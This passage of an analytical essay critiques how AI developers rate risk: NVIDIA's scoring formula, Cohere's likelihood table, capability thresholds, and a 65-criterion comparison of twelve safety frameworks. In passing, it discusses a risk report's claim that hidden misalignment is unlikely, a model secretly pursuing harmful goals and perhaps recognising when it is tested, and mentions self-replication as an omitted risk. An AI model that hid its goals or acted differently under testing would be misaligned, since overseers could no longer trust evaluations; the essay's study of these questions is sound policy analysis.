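The lost colour settings rank first, and would still rank first if the advice killed a thousand customers. The product category partly compensates for this, since a medical product gets more scrutiny than a shopping one, but it doesn't change the order of the hazards within a product. Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact score matters less than the relative level of different risks, but in this example the formula gets the relative level wrong.

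The five factors have 324 possible combinations, which produce only 36 different scores. The highest are 64, 48, 40 and 36, and only 18 combinations score above 32, the halfway point. The scores have gaps and ties like those in the RPN, on a smaller scale.

NVIDIA's template for recording an analysis shows a disinformation hazard with a score of 49, which no combination of ratings can produce. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. In the template, three controls then reduce the score to 5. A filter that blocks toxic prompts lowers the frequency, a limit on the number of requests slows the onset, and a hidden watermark makes the output easier to detect.

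If the true starting score was 64, these controls could not reduce it to 5. The hazard would still be permanent and random, so the lowest possible score would be 1 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. If the starting score was 48, the controls could reduce it to 5, but only if the filter cut the frequency from "high" to "very low". The figures may be placeholders, but an engineer who tried to learn the method by reproducing the example would fail.

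### Cohere's table of likelihood and severity

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, rates harms in words in the first version of its framework. It calls the ratings illustrative and limits them to business customers.

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory summaries of job applicants' CVs | high | high |
| Insecure code | medium to high | medium to high |
| Code for malware | low | high to very high |
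| Stories depicting child sexual abuse | low | very high |

Cohere rates the likelihood of discrimination "high" because there is "a large body of research on this potential harm". But the amount of research on a harm doesn't determine how often it happens. Reactor meltdowns, for example, are rare even though engineers have studied them in depth. The research on CV screening may well have found that discrimination is common, which would make the rating right, but then Cohere should base it on the rate the studies found.

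A lack of research also seems to keep some risks off the list. According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere left out nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of models replicating themselves, partly because studies of their likelihood were methodologically immature. If the amount of research determines both whether a harm is listed and whether it is rated "likely", a new kind of failure will be left out because nobody has had time to study it.

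Cohere instead bases the two "low" ratings on the assumption that businesses control how their staff use the software, so the ratings describe the risk that remains after the customer's safeguards. They would be too low for a customer without such controls, and Cohere acknowledges that a consumer chatbot built on the same models would have a different risk profile.

### Thresholds based on capability

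The largest developers mostly use capability thresholds, rather than likelihood ratings, to decide on safeguards. Each threshold describes something a model can do and the protection it then needs. The policy versions discussed here differ in age. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, in force since July, as its newest. The OpenAI example below comes from a September 2026 decision, and the Google DeepMind and Meta examples come from the texts that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

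| Company | Example of a threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Filters, vetted access, protection against theft of the model |
| OpenAI | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance | Stronger safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Reaches a "critical capability level", which brings a "heightened risk of severe harm" | Security matched to the level |
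| Meta | "Uniquely" enables a fully automated break-in to a well-protected company network | Stop development if safeguards fail |

The main argument for capability thresholds is that a company can test a model's capabilities before releasing it, whereas the probability of a catastrophe depends on attackers, defenders and users whom nobody can test. The experts who estimated catastrophic AI risks for MIT FutureTech had no track record to support their beliefs. A capability threshold also requires action before the first disaster, when a company using a matrix might still rate the danger "rare".

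On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the unreleased model Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI could conclude that Astra required stronger safeguards without predicting how many criminals would use it.

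Companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework as Astra approached the critical level. The revision may make the rules stricter, and the company's new monitoring was already adding about 20% to its computing costs. xAI's change is more troubling. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, that the final version of August 2025 did not, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. Neither this sequence nor a detection score just under the limit proves a motive, but both keep a risk from exceeding a limit.

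Relative thresholds can also shift without anyone editing them. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "uniquely" enables an attack, so once a competitor releases a model with the same ability, Meta's model no longer meets the threshold, even though it is as dangerous as before.

### The probability inside a threshold

The usual objection to capability thresholds is that choosing a threshold and its safeguards already involves a judgement about probability. Such a judgement might assume that one user in 10 million would try to make a biological weapon each year, and that a model would raise each such user's chance of success by one percentage point.

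| Who can use the model | Safeguards | Extra attacks expected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million members of the public | none | one every 2 years |
| 500 million members of the public | stop 99% of attempts | one every 200 years |
| 1,000 researchers | none | one every million years |

The model's capability is the same in all three rows. A company that considers the second row safe enough has accepted one extra attack every 200 years, whether or not it has done the calculation. Without the calculation, it can't explain why its safeguards should stop 99% of attempts rather than 90% or 99.99%.

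Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Companies would use risk estimates to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. Errors in the estimates would matter less from day to day, and outsiders could still see what level of risk the company had in mind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes close to stating a probability. For the weapons threshold in the table, it says a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This wording compares two probabilities but gives no figure for "significantly". Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

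Anthropic has to use likelihood words to argue its case in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The contents list includes the claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning that a model secretly pursues harmful goals in most situations, is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, two using "unlikely" and two using "somewhat unlikely". Four independent pieces of evidence can justify more confidence than any one of them, but if all four depended on the model not recognizing that it was being tested, they might justify little more than the best one alone. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that the model may be more aware of testing than Anthropic believes.

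### A threshold that a company met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research does include a number. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the previous pace, with automation as a plausible main cause. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. If models would normally gain the equivalent of a 9-fold increase in computing power in a year, they would gain an 81-fold increase at the doubled pace.

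Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how hard this threshold was to apply. Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The evaluation group METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. As with an RPN just under a cut-off, a factor of 1.97 is almost the same as a factor of 2 but doesn't meet the threshold.

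On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy lets the company count progress it "expects" as well as progress it observes. This is sensible, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But it means the company is acting on a forecast, which is a judgement of probability. The company did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when it expected it.

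Meeting a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

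Companies can also do more than their policies require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. An outsider could not have predicted that decision from the thresholds alone.

### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

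Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared 12 companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. The table shows some of the results.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
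| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The findings most relevant to matrices concern risk modelling, which means tracing how a capability could lead to harm. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios or chains of events. No company had given probabilities or severities for such scenarios, and none had defined the risk it would tolerate as a combination of the two. xAI came closest, with a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but a limit on severity means little without stating how often the company would accept such harm. No company had set a clear numerical target for its safeguards, such as stopping 99% of attempts at misuse.

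The researchers scored whether a framework contains a practice, not how good the practice is, so a company could raise its score by adding a badly designed matrix. They gave Cohere 75%, the highest score of the 12 companies, for prioritizing severe and probable risks, because it rates likelihood and severity. They also called NVIDIA's formula "sophisticated", but noted that it seems unconnected to any risk scenarios. Neither judgement accounts for Cohere's reason for its "high" rating or what NVIDIA leaves out of severity.

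The percentages share a flaw with the RPN, because the researchers averaged ordinal labels, using weights they chose themselves. A score of 50% means that a framework addresses a criterion "moderately", and 75% means that it does so "well". A median of 18% therefore doesn't mean that the typical framework contains 18% of what it should. Anthropic's lead over Cohere holds however the four areas are weighted, because Anthropic scored higher in all of them. But OpenAI, which is one point behind Anthropic, would come first if identifying and analysing risks counted twice as much as the other two areas.

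The study probably underestimates what a company would score if it copied the best practice on every criterion. The researchers calculated 51% overall and 28% for analysing risks, but OpenAI alone scored 28% in that area. On one of the area's criteria, security targets described in words, G42 scored 90% and OpenAI 10%, so combining the best scores should give more than 28% for analysing risks and more than 51% overall.

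SaferAI disclosed that it had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's scores don't reflect the changes of February 2026. The study's benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Anthropic's explanation that it can't yet specify its tests in advance partly answers such criticism, although the company did not write it as a reply. It is a fair reason for leaving out the details of a test, but a weaker one for leaving out the level of risk a company would accept, because that is a decision about values and doesn't depend on knowing how the next model will behave.

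California law may discourage companies from being more specific, because it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. The state can check a promise to keep successful misuse below 1% much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.
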